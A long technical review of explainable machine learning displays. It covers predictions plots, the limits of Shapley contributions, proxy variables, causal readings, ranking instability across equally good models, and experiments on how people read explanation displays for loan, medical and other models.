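The theorem has two further conditions. First, the input must be able to take a continuous range of values around the case, and some of the reference data must lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second condition.

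Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with an input near the case, and decides from the contributions alone. The theorem compares two rates of correct answers, one for models that rise and one for models that fall, each taken for the worst model of its kind. It proves that

worst-case rate for rising models + worst-case rate for falling models ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves a sum of 1 without looking at the model at all.

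A contribution compares the case with the reference data, which may be far away, so it may not show how the output changes near the case. For example, the output could rise with income near an applicant's own income but be much higher for very low incomes. The average prediction would then be higher than the applicant's, and income would have a negative contribution even though earning a little more would raise the output. One can produce any contribution by changing the distant part of the curve, without changing the part near the applicant.

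A linear formula doesn't satisfy the richness condition, because its slope has to be the same everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues exclude linear models for this reason. If the reader knows the case's value and the average, the slope follows from the term:

b_j = f_j / (x_j − mean of x_j)

This fails only when the value is exactly average, because the term is then zero whatever the slope. The sign of the term alone isn't enough, even for a linear formula. Braund, a passenger on the *Titanic*, had a positive age term, but a higher age would have lowered his predicted chance of survival.

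Labelled axes avoid the problem for a linear model, because any two labels on an axis give the slope. In an additive model with flexible curves, a feature's curve may rise near the case and fall elsewhere, and a single contribution can't show whether it rises or falls at a given point. A plot of the whole curve can show this, and the theorem doesn't rule it out, because it only limits what people can learn from contributions.

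The problem also occurs in models much simpler than neural networks. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the contribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time for curves of the form ax^n − x with a random a.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether contributions showed the direction in which an input should change to raise the output. Shapley values performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. The test considered only whether a contribution was above a threshold and ignored whether the input's value was above or below average. The same test would do no better than guessing even on linear formulas with symmetric inputs, so the experiment understates how much a careful reader could learn.

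Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. This takes two runs for a linear formula. For models with ten inputs and a limit on how steeply the output can change, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect at least 90% of those that respond noticeably to a small change.

### Omitted variables and proxies

A predictions plot has no axis for a variable that isn't in the formula, but the other terms may still carry its effect. Displacement does this when somebody removes top speed from the horsepower formula. The same can happen when a lender leaves out sex or a court leaves out race. An input that takes over the effect of a missing variable is a *proxy* for it.

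Suppose that outcomes differ by 10 points on average between two groups of equal size, and that the formula leaves out group membership. It has one input, which has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.8 with the group. Least squares gives this input a coefficient anyway, because it helps to predict the group and therefore the outcome. The average predictions for the two groups then differ by

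R² × 10 = 0.8² × 10 = 6.4 points

Here R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the inputs explain. Leaving out the group removed only about a third of the gap.

Several weak proxies can together preserve even more of the gap. Five inputs that are uncorrelated with each other, but each have a correlation of 0.4 with group membership, would together explain 5 × 0.16 = 80% of the variation in membership, so the gap would be 8 points. The plot would show five terms with a spread of only 2 points each, and none would look suspicious.

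An auditor who knows each person's group can check for this by averaging every term within each group. The differences between the group averages add up exactly to the gap in the average total. In this example, each of the five terms would contribute 1.6 points. The check identifies the terms that produce the gap, but it doesn't prove that they are only proxies. Income, for instance, may differ between groups and also affect whether people can repay a loan.

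### Causal readings

It's tempting to read an arrow on a predictions plot as the effect of changing that input in the world. Martin and Haufe give an example in which this would be absurd. A doctor tests patients for diabetes by measuring their blood glucose, but they have ignored her instructions and eaten breakfast. Glucose follows the equation

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

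Carbohydrates are in grams and diabetes is 0 or 1. Carbohydrates at breakfast are unrelated to diabetes, which 15% of patients have, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. From these numbers, one can derive the best possible formula for the log-odds of diabetes:

log-odds = 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrates − 43.7

In a predictions plot, the carbohydrate term would have a downward arrow and half the spread of the glucose term. Ten more grams of carbohydrates would divide the predicted odds of diabetes by about five. Carbohydrates don't protect against diabetes, but a big breakfast can also explain a high glucose reading, so the same reading is weaker evidence of the disease. Carbohydrates are a suppressor, and the row sum of their term is zero.

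In another simulated example, the inputs are body mass index and two measures of blood sugar. A high body mass index alone is associated with a higher risk of diabetes, but Shapley values that condition on the other inputs make it appear to lower the risk. Among people with the same blood sugar, a high body mass index partly explains the reading, so diabetes is less likely.

Martin and Haufe's solution, *cc-Shapley*, calculates what would happen if somebody set the other inputs to given values instead of observing them. Setting glucose to a fixed value would break its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates get no credit. Carbohydrates still help to interpret the glucose reading, but glucose gets the credit for this. In the other example, body mass index becomes a sign of higher risk again.

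The method requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and a wrong diagram would produce wrong values. It also takes a lot of computation because it fits two models for every input and every set of other inputs.

Even with a correct diagram, the values don't show which input a person should change. Martin and Haufe set the other inputs but only observe the one they are explaining. In the breakfast example, glucose gets all the credit because diabetes raises it, but skipping breakfast to lower the reading would not cure the disease.

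## Whether another equally good model would give the same picture

A predictions plot describes one fitted formula and doesn't show how different the plot might have been. Rousseeuw deliberately takes the formula as given, and his plot has no intervals for the spreads or the arrows. The plot is enough to explain an applicant's result under a bank's existing formula, but it can't establish that weight matters more than acceleration for fuel use, because another formula that fits equally well might reverse the order.

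Three things can change the picture:

- **A new sample.** Different cars or passengers would have led to different coefficients.
- **A new random seed.** Many training methods make random choices, such as the starting weights of a neural network. The seed is a number that fixes these choices.
- **A different model with about the same accuracy.** It may use other inputs, or divide the same effect differently between them.

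A new seed doesn't change an ordinary linear regression, which has only one least-squares solution unless some input is an exact linear combination of the others. When an input is such a combination, R leaves a coefficient blank, and the plotting function in *R/predsplot.R* stops with an error.

### How uncertain the spreads are

If we treat the standard deviation of a numerical or two-category input as known, the spread of its term has the same relative error as its coefficient, which is 1 divided by the absolute t-value. The table applies this to the coefficients Rousseeuw prints.

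| Formula | Term | Spread | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel use (gallons per thousand miles) | Weight | 4.49 | 0.73 | 3.05 to 5.93 |
| | Acceleration | 4.33 | 0.78 | 2.78 to 5.87 |
| | Fuel type | 4.10 | 0.61 | 2.91 to 5.30 |
| Horsepower | Displacement | 91.8 | 4.1 | 83.7 to 99.9 |
| | Top speed | 68.4 | 3.8 | 60.9 to 75.9 |
| | Length | 5.8 | 2.7 | 0.4 to 11.2 |

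The order of the first three axes in the fuel plot is close to arbitrary. Even if the true gap between weight and acceleration equaled the estimated 0.16, a new sample of similar cars would reverse their order about 45% of the time. In the horsepower formula, the gap between displacement and top speed is 23.4, about 3.2 times its standard error of 7.3, so their order is fairly secure. That standard error is larger than it would be if the two estimates were independent, because samples that give too large an effect for displacement tend to give too small an effect for top speed.

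The loan formula has the same problem as the fuel formula. The spreads for instalment rate, amount and age differ by only 0.01 and 0.02, while a rough calculation gives each spread a standard error of at least 0.07.

The arrows can also change direction. Even if the true *Titanic* coefficient for parents and children equalled its small positive estimate, the arrow would point down in about 23% of new samples. The spread alone wouldn't show this because it can't be negative. Even an input of pure noise gets a positive spread, typically about 2 horsepower when added to the horsepower formula.

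### Refitting the model many times

The shortcut doesn't work for driven wheels, whose spread depends on two coefficients, or for most models other than regressions. Its usual standard errors also assume that prediction errors are about equally variable for all cars. One car uses 56 gallons per thousand miles more than the fuel formula predicts, seven times the typical error. Refitting the model on resampled data shows how much the result depends on such cases:

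1. Draw as many cases as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. This is a *bootstrap sample*. To study seeds instead, keep the data and change the seed.
2. Repeat the entire fitting procedure, including any choice of inputs or transformations.
3. Compute the new model's prediction terms for the original cases, centred over those cases.
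4. Record the spread of each term, the direction of each arrow and the order of each pair of terms.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. Report the middle 95% of each spread and the *flip rate* of each pair, which is the share of refits that put the pair in its less common order.

A flip rate of 50% means that either order is equally likely. With 200 refits, a flip rate of 10% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Refitting a regression takes a fraction of a second, but refitting a large neural network that many times may be impractical.

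Using the same cases in step 3 prevents changes in the data from looking like changes in the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained boosted trees on 30 measurements of breast tumours, which form 435 pairs. The number of pairs with flip rates above 10% was 162 when each model had its own split into training and test cases, and 102 when all models shared one split. Sharing a split also kept the training data constant, so the test cases may not explain the whole difference.

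Stability across seeds and stability across training samples need separate checks. In another of their tests, changing only the seed made 67 pairs unstable, and changing only the training rows made 45 unstable. When they turned off the random selection of rows and columns during training, all 50 seeds produced identical rankings. Checking only seeds would then show perfect stability, although new data could still change the ranking.

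### Adding uncertainty to the plot

The most direct display would show every refit's distributions as faint outlines. With seven terms and 50 refits, that makes 350 outlines, and readers could easily confuse variation between cars with variation between models.

A narrow strip below the axes would be clearer. It could show an interval for each spread and a bracket joining neighbouring axes whose order flips in more than 10% of refits. An arrow whose direction often changes could be hollow. For eight terms, this adds eight intervals and at most seven brackets, while a full table of flip rates would have 28 entries. In the fuel plot, one bracket would join weight, acceleration and fuel type.

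For a single case, a short bar showing uncertainty could replace each mark. Braund's age term on the *Titanic*, for example, is +0.31 with a standard error of about 0.05. A staircase is less suitable because uncertainty about an early step makes the positions of all the later ones uncertain too.

A separate chart, like the one in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), avoids the clutter. It plots each input's importance against how much that importance varies between models, relative to its average. Important but unstable inputs are easy to find on this chart, but it doesn't show which pairs of inputs swap places in the ranking.

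### Formulas that fit almost equally well

Even with the data and seed fixed, other models may predict almost as accurately as the fitted one. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The *Rashomon set* contains all models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error.

The horsepower formula shows how much this tolerance matters. Suppose someone raises the coefficient for top speed by 17%, lowers the one for displacement by 13%, and adjusts the intercept to keep the same average prediction. Both terms then have a spread of 80 horsepower. The errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the inputs, so the mean squared error rises by the variance of the change in the predictions:

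11.6² + 11.8² − 2 × 0.80 × 11.6 × 11.8 ≈ 55

This is an increase of about 4% in squared error. The typical error goes from 37.4 to 38.2 horsepower, and the share of variance explained falls from 94.1% to 93.8%. A slightly larger change would put top speed first. The order is therefore unlikely to change with a new sample, but it could change if an analyst considers a formula with 5% more squared error equally good.

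The calculation has a simple general form. Take two inputs with standard deviations of 1 and correlation ρ, and move an amount δ from one coefficient to the other. The mean squared error rises by

2δ² × (1 − ρ)

At a correlation of 0.80, this is 0.4δ². At 0.998, as in Rousseeuw's sum-and-difference experiment, it is 0.004δ², so a shift ten times as large reduces accuracy by the same amount. Collecting more data reduces the sampling error of the coefficients but doesn't shrink the set of formulas within a fixed tolerance.

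### The ranking impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking of inputs can't have all three of the following properties if correlated inputs can swap roles:

- *Faithful*: if a model gives one input more importance than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for all the models under consideration.
- *Complete*: the ranking decides the order of every pair, without ties.

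Completeness here is unrelated to the completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about single models, where it means that contributions add up to the prediction.

The premise is that there are two inputs, A and B, and two models that disagree about them. Model 1 gives A more importance, and model 2 gives B more. The argument then takes four steps:

1. A complete ranking must put one of the inputs first. Suppose it is A.
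2. A stable ranking must also put A first for model 2.
3. A ranking faithful to model 2 must put B first, which is a contradiction.
4. If the ranking puts B first instead, model 1 produces the same contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof assumes nothing beyond the premise, so the practical question is whether two such models exist.

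If A and B are interchangeable in the data, meaning that swapping them leaves all the statistical relationships the same, then swapping them in a model gives an equally accurate model with their importance reversed. If the training method also treats both inputs alike, each order is equally likely (ignoring exact ties), so any fixed ranking of A and B is wrong for about half of the models.

Correlation alone doesn't make inputs interchangeable. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%. But in loan data from the company Lending Club, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86 and never changed places, because age contributed about three times as much.

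A predictions plot is faithful to its formula and normally ranks every term, so under the theorem its ranking is not stable across equally good models. This does not make the plot wrong. If there is only one model to consider, as in a least-squares fit to fixed data, a ranking can be faithful, complete and stable. Rankings disagree again when somebody collects new data or accepts slightly less accurate formulas.

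A ranking can also make a trivial disagreement look serious. In a linear regression on two interchangeable inputs, more data brings the two estimated spreads closer together. Their order may still flip, but the plots become nearly identical.

Boosted trees can disagree much more. Each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and Caraker and colleagues argue that the input chosen first keeps an advantage in later trees. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, a single larger model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible rankings of any method they tested. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, it scored 0.938, compared with 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model and about 0.977 for averaging over independently trained models.

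The formula for the size of this advantage is less reliable than the theorem. For a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that trees use the favoured input 5.3 times as often as the others in its group, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

### How common unstable rankings are

To estimate how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 (ignoring signs) had a flip rate above 10%. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, with a 95% interval of 56% to 77%.

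| Number of inputs | Unstable datasets |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| 20 or more | 40 of 43 (93%) |

Part of this difference comes from the definition. A single unstable pair is enough to meet it, even if both inputs barely matter, and a dataset with more inputs has more pairs.

Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a conservative estimate because using 20 models misses about two thirds of pairs with a true flip rate of 10%. But by their own calculation, a pair with a true flip rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they behaved independently, it would have a 90% chance of being labelled unstable. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 68%. The estimate is for boosted trees with random row and column selection, not linear regressions.

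The choice of model can have large consequences for individuals. In a simulation of loan decisions with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants had a main reason for refusal that depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

### Averaging over 25 models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, averages the importance of each input over about 25 independently trained models and reports a tie if the data don't clearly separate two inputs. The full version also varies the training settings, discards inaccurate models and selects a diverse subset. In their simulations with strong correlations, averaging over models that differed only in their seed made the rankings about as stable as the full version did.

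To detect ties, they compute the difference in importance between two inputs in each model, and then

Z = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √M)

where M is the number of models. If Z is between −1.96 and 1.96, they report a tie. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate within groups of correlated inputs from 19% to 4%.

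Some pairs need far more models. To keep the flip rate of the averages at 5%, the number of models averaged, M, must be about 2.71 × (standard deviation / average difference)². For the two tumour measurements, the average difference is only about 0.15 standard deviations, so M must be about 120. Averages of 25 models flipped 30% of the time. The paper reports no flips for averages of 50 models, but there were only 50 models, so every such average probably used the same ones.

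Passing the test also means less than Caraker and colleagues suggest. They call the order stable if Z is at least 1.96, which with 25 models takes an average difference of only 0.39 standard deviations. By their own formula, about 35% of individual models would then have the opposite order. The test shows whether the order of the averages is settled, so the flip rate of the individual models should be reported next to it.

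The most important limit is that the average describes a group of models, not the one in use. American lenders must explain a loan refusal by giving the factors they actually scored. Caraker and colleagues recommend the averaged ranking for these explanations, but an explanation based on it might include a factor that the lender's own model barely used for that applicant. The lender should take the reasons from its own model and use the other models to check how arbitrary those reasons are.

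A lender could also make decisions with the average of all 25 models. If each model is a sum of one term per input, averaging the signed terms for each input gives exactly the terms of the combined model. A predictions plot of these terms would describe the model in use, but the lender would have to maintain 25 models or merge them into one.

### Additive models with more than one explanation

Zhang and colleagues describe two reasons why an additive model can have several explanations for the same predictions. The simpler reason is that adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves the total unchanged. Centring the terms solves this problem but not the second one, concurvity.

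They illustrate concurvity with simulated data in which the outcome is

Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

The fifth input is almost exactly the square of the third, so X₃⁶ can replace X₅³. The table shows the typical prediction errors of neural additive models with different inputs, averaged over five seeds.

| Inputs | Error on new data |
|---|---|
| All | 0.521 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.528 |
| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.539 |

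The two smaller models differ by about 0.01, roughly as much as each varies between seeds. One plot would have an axis for X₅ and the other an axis for X₃, although only X₅ appears in the equation for the outcome. Refitting either model with the same inputs would never reveal the alternative, so step 2 above includes the choice of inputs.

A method that always selects the same inputs would remove the disagreement, but other inputs could still predict equally well. Zhang and colleagues think one predictable model may be enough for automated decisions. For learning about the data, they recommend showing several good models to experts who may know which inputs make sense.

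### What all the good models share

Instead of averaging, an analyst can report only the comparisons on which all the good models agree. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) takes this approach. If every model in the Rashomon set ranks weight above driven wheels but the models differ on weight and acceleration, the result is a partial order that keeps the first comparison and leaves the second open. This is stricter than a tie based on averages, because a single model that ranks a pair differently leaves that pair undecided. The tolerance therefore strongly affects how many comparisons remain.

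*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) combines this idea with resampling. It examines the good models for many bootstrap samples and reports a distribution of each input's importance, which reflects the choice of both model and data. For additive models, *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) defines the set of good models by a score that penalizes complicated curves as well as prediction errors, so a model that predicts well can still fall outside the set if it is too complicated.

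Averages can also hide distinct groups of models. If half of the models rely on one input and half on another, both inputs look moderately important on average, though this may not be true of any single model. Kaden, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Rashomon Sets for Determination of Stable and Plausible Model Explanations*, trained 100 small neural networks on each of three datasets, then clustered the similarly accurate ones by how they ranked the inputs. They found two or three clusters per dataset, few enough for an expert to examine one plot from each.

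However, the clusters depended heavily on the measure of importance. Kaden and colleagues compared clusters based on Shapley values with clusters based on the networks' weights, using a score that is 1 when the clusters are identical and about 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. The scores were 0.26, 0.09 and 0.07. Before presenting two clusters as different strategies, an analyst should check that they also appear with another measure.

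## How well people read these displays

Readers can misunderstand a formula even when a plot describes it correctly. No published experiment appears to have tested how people read the predictions plot, its staircase style or the term correlation display. Rousseeuw hopes the plot will be helpful but reports no test with readers. The evidence comes from related displays, mostly ones that show contributions for a single case.

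### Six displays of the same loan decisions

The most useful comparison is by Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*. They ran eleven online surveys with 818 participants, about three quarters of whom said they were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it. Six of the surveys, with 438 participants, compared existing displays, and each participant saw only one display.

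All six displays explained the same model, a set of boosted trees that recommended loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. The model was heavily biased against women, approving loans for 24% of men but only 1.4% of women in a test set. Participants saw seven scenarios: three with a man, three with a woman, and one with a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different recommendations.

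Four of the displays show a contribution for each input: LIME's bar chart, the waterfall plot, the force plot, and a table with coloured rows from the Python package ELI5. Kaufman and colleagues used the same contributions in the same order in all four, so only the design differed. The fifth display, *ceteris-paribus profiles*, is a set of small plots of how the prediction would change if one input changed and the others stayed fixed. The sixth, *anchors*, gives if-then rules that nearly guarantee the model's decision.

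For each scenario, participants said whether the model would approve the loan, which input had the most predictive power, and which inputs pushed the model towards yes or no. The comprehension score is the number of correct answers. Other questions measured how biased participants thought the model was and how much they trusted it.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
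| LIME bars | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| Waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| Force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The four displays with explicit contributions average 39.0 points, and the other two average 23.5. The differences among the first four are much smaller. LIME scores only 1.5 points higher than the waterfall plot, and its display also includes a chart of the predicted probabilities and a table of the applicant's values. Its lead therefore doesn't show that bars from a common baseline are easier to read than stacked ones.

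The scores also depend on the questions asked. With LIME, 27.8 of the 41.2 points came from identifying the direction of each input's effect, which the bars show directly. Readers of ceteris-paribus profiles had to infer an input's importance from how much its curve went up and down, and Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles weren't designed to show importance. A test that asked what would happen if the applicant worked ten more hours a week might have favoured the profiles.

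Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. The correlation between how well they felt they understood the model and their comprehension score was only 0.33, so their self-ratings accounted for about 11% of the variance in scores. A designer will therefore learn little about whether people can read a plot by asking them if it is clear.

### Why better understanding lowered trust

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Kaufman and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias, which people notice more easily when they understand the explanation. In their analysis, each additional point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each additional point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.63 points of trust per point of comprehension. Once the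 analysis accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

These are correlations, and the measure of perceived bias is broad. Participants scored higher on it if they disagreed that the model uses all the inputs it should, so someone who only wanted the model to consider credit history would count as perceiving more bias. General disapproval of the model could therefore explain part of the link between perceived bias and trust.

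Three follow-up experiments with altered displays or models give stronger evidence. The table shows the effects as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
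| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Making the display more complex | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first experiment, pointing at a profile revealed the model's output and the size and direction of each input's effect. This feature changed comprehension more than anything else tested. The comparison group came from the earlier surveys, so chance differences between the two rounds of recruitment could have affected the result.

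The second experiment used the same display for two models. The fairer model approved loans at similar rates for men and women and for younger and older people, and its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 81.4% for the other model. Participants trusted the fairer model more, which is what a good explanation should achieve.

In the third study, one group could open ceteris-paribus profiles by pointing at an input, while the other saw a simpler display without numbered axes. The model was equally biased for both groups and their comprehension was almost the same, but the group with the more complex display noticed less bias and trusted the model more. A company could use such a display to make an unfair model look acceptable.

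Self-interest mattered more than any of these changes. Participants trusted the model much more when they expected it to approve them for a loan or agreed that it should refuse them (d = 1.26). A refused applicant may therefore distrust even a clear and accurate explanation.

### Predicting what a model will do

People could mostly answer the questions about loans by reading values off the display. Predicting the model's output for a new case is harder, because people have to apply what they have learned.

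Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested how well 340 people could use explanations to predict which of two classes a neural network would choose for a wine or a mushroom. Participants saw six attributes of each item. The explanation was a linear formula's weights for some participants, a decision tree for others, and both for the rest. It was on the screen in some trials and hidden in others. Guessing would have been right half the time, and following the explanation perfectly would have been right 90% of the time.

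People were right in 78.7% of mushroom trials and 74.8% of wine trials when they could see the decision tree, and in 63.9% of each when it was hidden. Weights worked better for wine, where the relationships were closer to linear. People who had learned from weights were right in 72.3% of wine trials from memory, but in only 65.6% of mushroom trials even with the weights visible. Seeing the weights again gave no significant advantage over remembering them, but this doesn't show that weights are useless, because everyone in that group had already seen them.

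Participants had even more trouble changing one attribute so that the network would predict a different class. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with the tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had already excluded another 300 people, nearly half of everyone who took part, for failing simple questions about the display.

A predictions plot should be easier to use than these weights because the software has already multiplied each weight by the attribute's value. Participants had to do that themselves and then add up the results, and one student in a preliminary study called the exact arithmetic too complicated. Readers of a predictions plot still have to do the addition, which the student found hardest when the total was close to the boundary between the classes. A marked distribution also helps least when the total is close to that boundary.

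Accurate contributions don't guarantee that people can predict a model's output. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw heatmaps that highlighted the parts of a time series that mattered to a classifier. They predicted the classifier's output less well when the heatmaps were moderately wrong, but making the heatmaps worse had little further effect. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some participants predicted the output well.

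### Bar charts and heatmaps

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) compared bar charts with heatmaps of the same contributions. Its model, which is close to the formulas behind a predictions plot, adds up the scores of the words in a sentence and classifies the sentence as positive if the total is above zero. The heatmap coloured each word by its importance, and the bar chart showed a bar for each word.

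Participants studied 20 examples and then predicted the model's output for new sentences. Fifty people saw heatmaps, 50 saw bar charts and 50 saw no explanation. Half of each group could also type in their own sentences. Another 50 saw versions of the model with random noise and no explanation.

People shown heatmaps felt better able to predict the model than people shown bar charts, but their predictions were not significantly better. They also trusted the model less. Across all 200 participants, the correlation between felt and actual ability was 0.05, even weaker than the link Kaufman and colleagues found. Random noise made people predict the model less accurately, but they did not feel less able to predict it.

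The study gives no reason to prefer heatmaps for explaining a prediction, but it also isn't good evidence that the format never matters. Groups of 50 are too small to detect a modest difference, and neither display showed whether a word counted for or against a positive result. Participants could also guess the output from their own reading of a sentence, which would be harder with a loan application.

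Schuff and colleagues suggest that people may underestimate values shown as bars and recommend drawing each bar inside a pale bar of full length. They didn't test this, and it would be hard to apply to prediction terms, which can be positive or negative and have no natural maximum.

### Conclusions the plot doesn't support

An older experiment shows that people can read a display correctly and still draw false conclusions from it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 British adults four kinds of explanation of a medical model, including a bar chart of how important each input was to the model overall. Participants judged statements as true, false or impossible to infer.

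For the bar chart, 68% correctly judged a statement about what it showed. Another statement was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The chart didn't show the direction of effects, so the correct answer was that it was impossible to tell. Xuan and colleagues' regression results imply that only about 20% of people recognized when the bar chart lacked the information needed to judge a statement, fewer than the third expected from random guessing among the three answers. People who answered incorrectly were more confident than those who answered correctly.

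The arrows in a predictions plot show this missing direction, but they may encourage other mistakes, such as thinking that a shorter loan would make someone more likely to repay. Additive explanations of individual predictions may also mislead people. Xuan and colleagues report that Chromik and colleagues found people drawing conclusions about a whole model from them.

According to *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) compared counsellors who saw Shapley values with a control group and concluded that such explanations can let people's prior beliefs influence their decisions.

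*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews in which heart specialists and other health professionals liked bar charts of Shapley values. One clinician approved because the most important input was the one they would have guessed, though a wrong model could also match a clinician's guess. Several participants found the axis labels and units unclear until someone explained them, and one wanted normal ranges added.

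Frequent use doesn't show that people understand a display. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at Shapley explanations of their schedules, and those who used them more were more satisfied. The study didn't check whether the nurses read the explanations correctly.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, finds that people improved more with AI help when the AI provided an explanation. This comparison is between different studies, which may also differ in other ways. Overall, people with AI did better than people alone, but they did not outperform whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

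The benefit of an explanation seems to depend on whether people can check it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people looked for deceptive texts with help from an AI. All three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. Someone who sees a highlighted phrase can reread it and judge whether it sounds deceptive, but a loan officer can't tell from an application whether −0.847 is the right contribution for a four-year loan.

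Evidence on over-trust is mixed. Schuff and colleagues cite one study in which explanations helped people judge whether stock price predictions were correct, and later work in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong outputs. They also cite a study in which people preferred and trusted an interface that led to worse decisions. Kaufman and colleagues measured trust only with a questionnaire about a biased model, so their results don't show whether a contribution plot would help someone reject a particular wrong prediction, though the Kia Rio's plausible-looking staircase suggests that it often wouldn't.

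### What carries over to the predictions plot

The benefit of showing explicit values is the finding most likely to apply to these plots. In a predictions plot for one case, readers have to estimate each term's height from an axis at the far left. Printing the term's value beside its mark would remove this step.

These experiments don't settle the choice between marked distributions and staircases. LIME's bars resemble the marked distribution because they start from a common zero, and the waterfall plot resembles the staircase, but their scores were too close and the displays differed in too many other ways to show which layout is easier to read. None of the displays had grey distributions behind the contributions, so the experiments also don't show whether these distributions help readers or distract them.

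The results for heatmaps don't apply to the term correlation display, even though it is also a grid of coloured cells, because none of these studies asked people to combine a cell's colour with its area. Until someone tests this, it would be sensible to print the most important covariances as shares of the total variance.

### Choices for different readers

For a lay reader, a simplified version of the marked distribution is probably best, with one bar per input starting from zero. The log-odds can be multiplied by 100 and rounded to whole points. For the 22-year-old loan applicant, this gives −85 for the loan's duration and +38 for its purpose, and all seven terms still add up to −106, apart from rounding. The probabilities are better stated in words: "The formula gives this loan a 48% chance of success, compared with 72% for an average loan. The four-year duration lowered the estimate most."

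*ContextualSHAP* (2025) offers some support for adding text. In an earlier study by the same researchers, a plot with a written summary significantly improved comprehension. This evidence is weak because they describe comprehension as a subjective judgement.

The lay version can leave out the centercept, or starting value, as a separate item. In the surveys by Kaufman and colleagues, 52 participants named it among the least helpful features for understanding the model, and 16 named it among the most helpful. Colour was the most popular feature, but participants found red for positive contributions counterintuitive. Rousseeuw's software also uses red for positive contributions, so a bank should change that colour. The caption should also warn against the most likely false conclusion, for example: "This chart shows how the formula reached its result. It does not show that changing an answer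 would make repayment more likely."

An analyst needs the full plot with its distributions. The three machine learning experts Kleinau and colleagues consulted wanted to know what was unusual about a case, and the distributions show this well. In medicine, the plot should mark the normal range separately, because most patients in a dataset may be ill. To discourage readers from trusting predictions too much, the plot should show the actual outcome next to the prediction wherever it is known. For the Kia, it would show the official 74 miles per gallon beside the predicted 158.

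An auditor looking for discrimination should start with pairs of cases that differ only in the protected characteristic, like the man and woman in the loan surveys. In Rousseeuw's loan formula, their profile lines would differ only on the axis for sex, by 0.456. If the formula doesn't include sex, the auditor should compare each term's average for men with its average for women. Both checks produce numbers, which matters because the third follow-up experiment changed how biased a model seemed without changing the model. The auditor should also ask for a simple version of any interactive display, in case its extra features hide something.

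Anyone who plans to show such a plot to many people can test it first. Kaufman and colleagues estimated that 35 to 68 participants per display would be enough to detect differences on individual questions. The test should ask what the formula predicts, which input contributed most and which inputs lowered the result, and include a few questions whose right answer is "the plot doesn't show this". Some participants should get a plot with meaningless contents, to check whether the real plot helps people make better decisions. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), professional fraud analysts saw some explanations made of random features.
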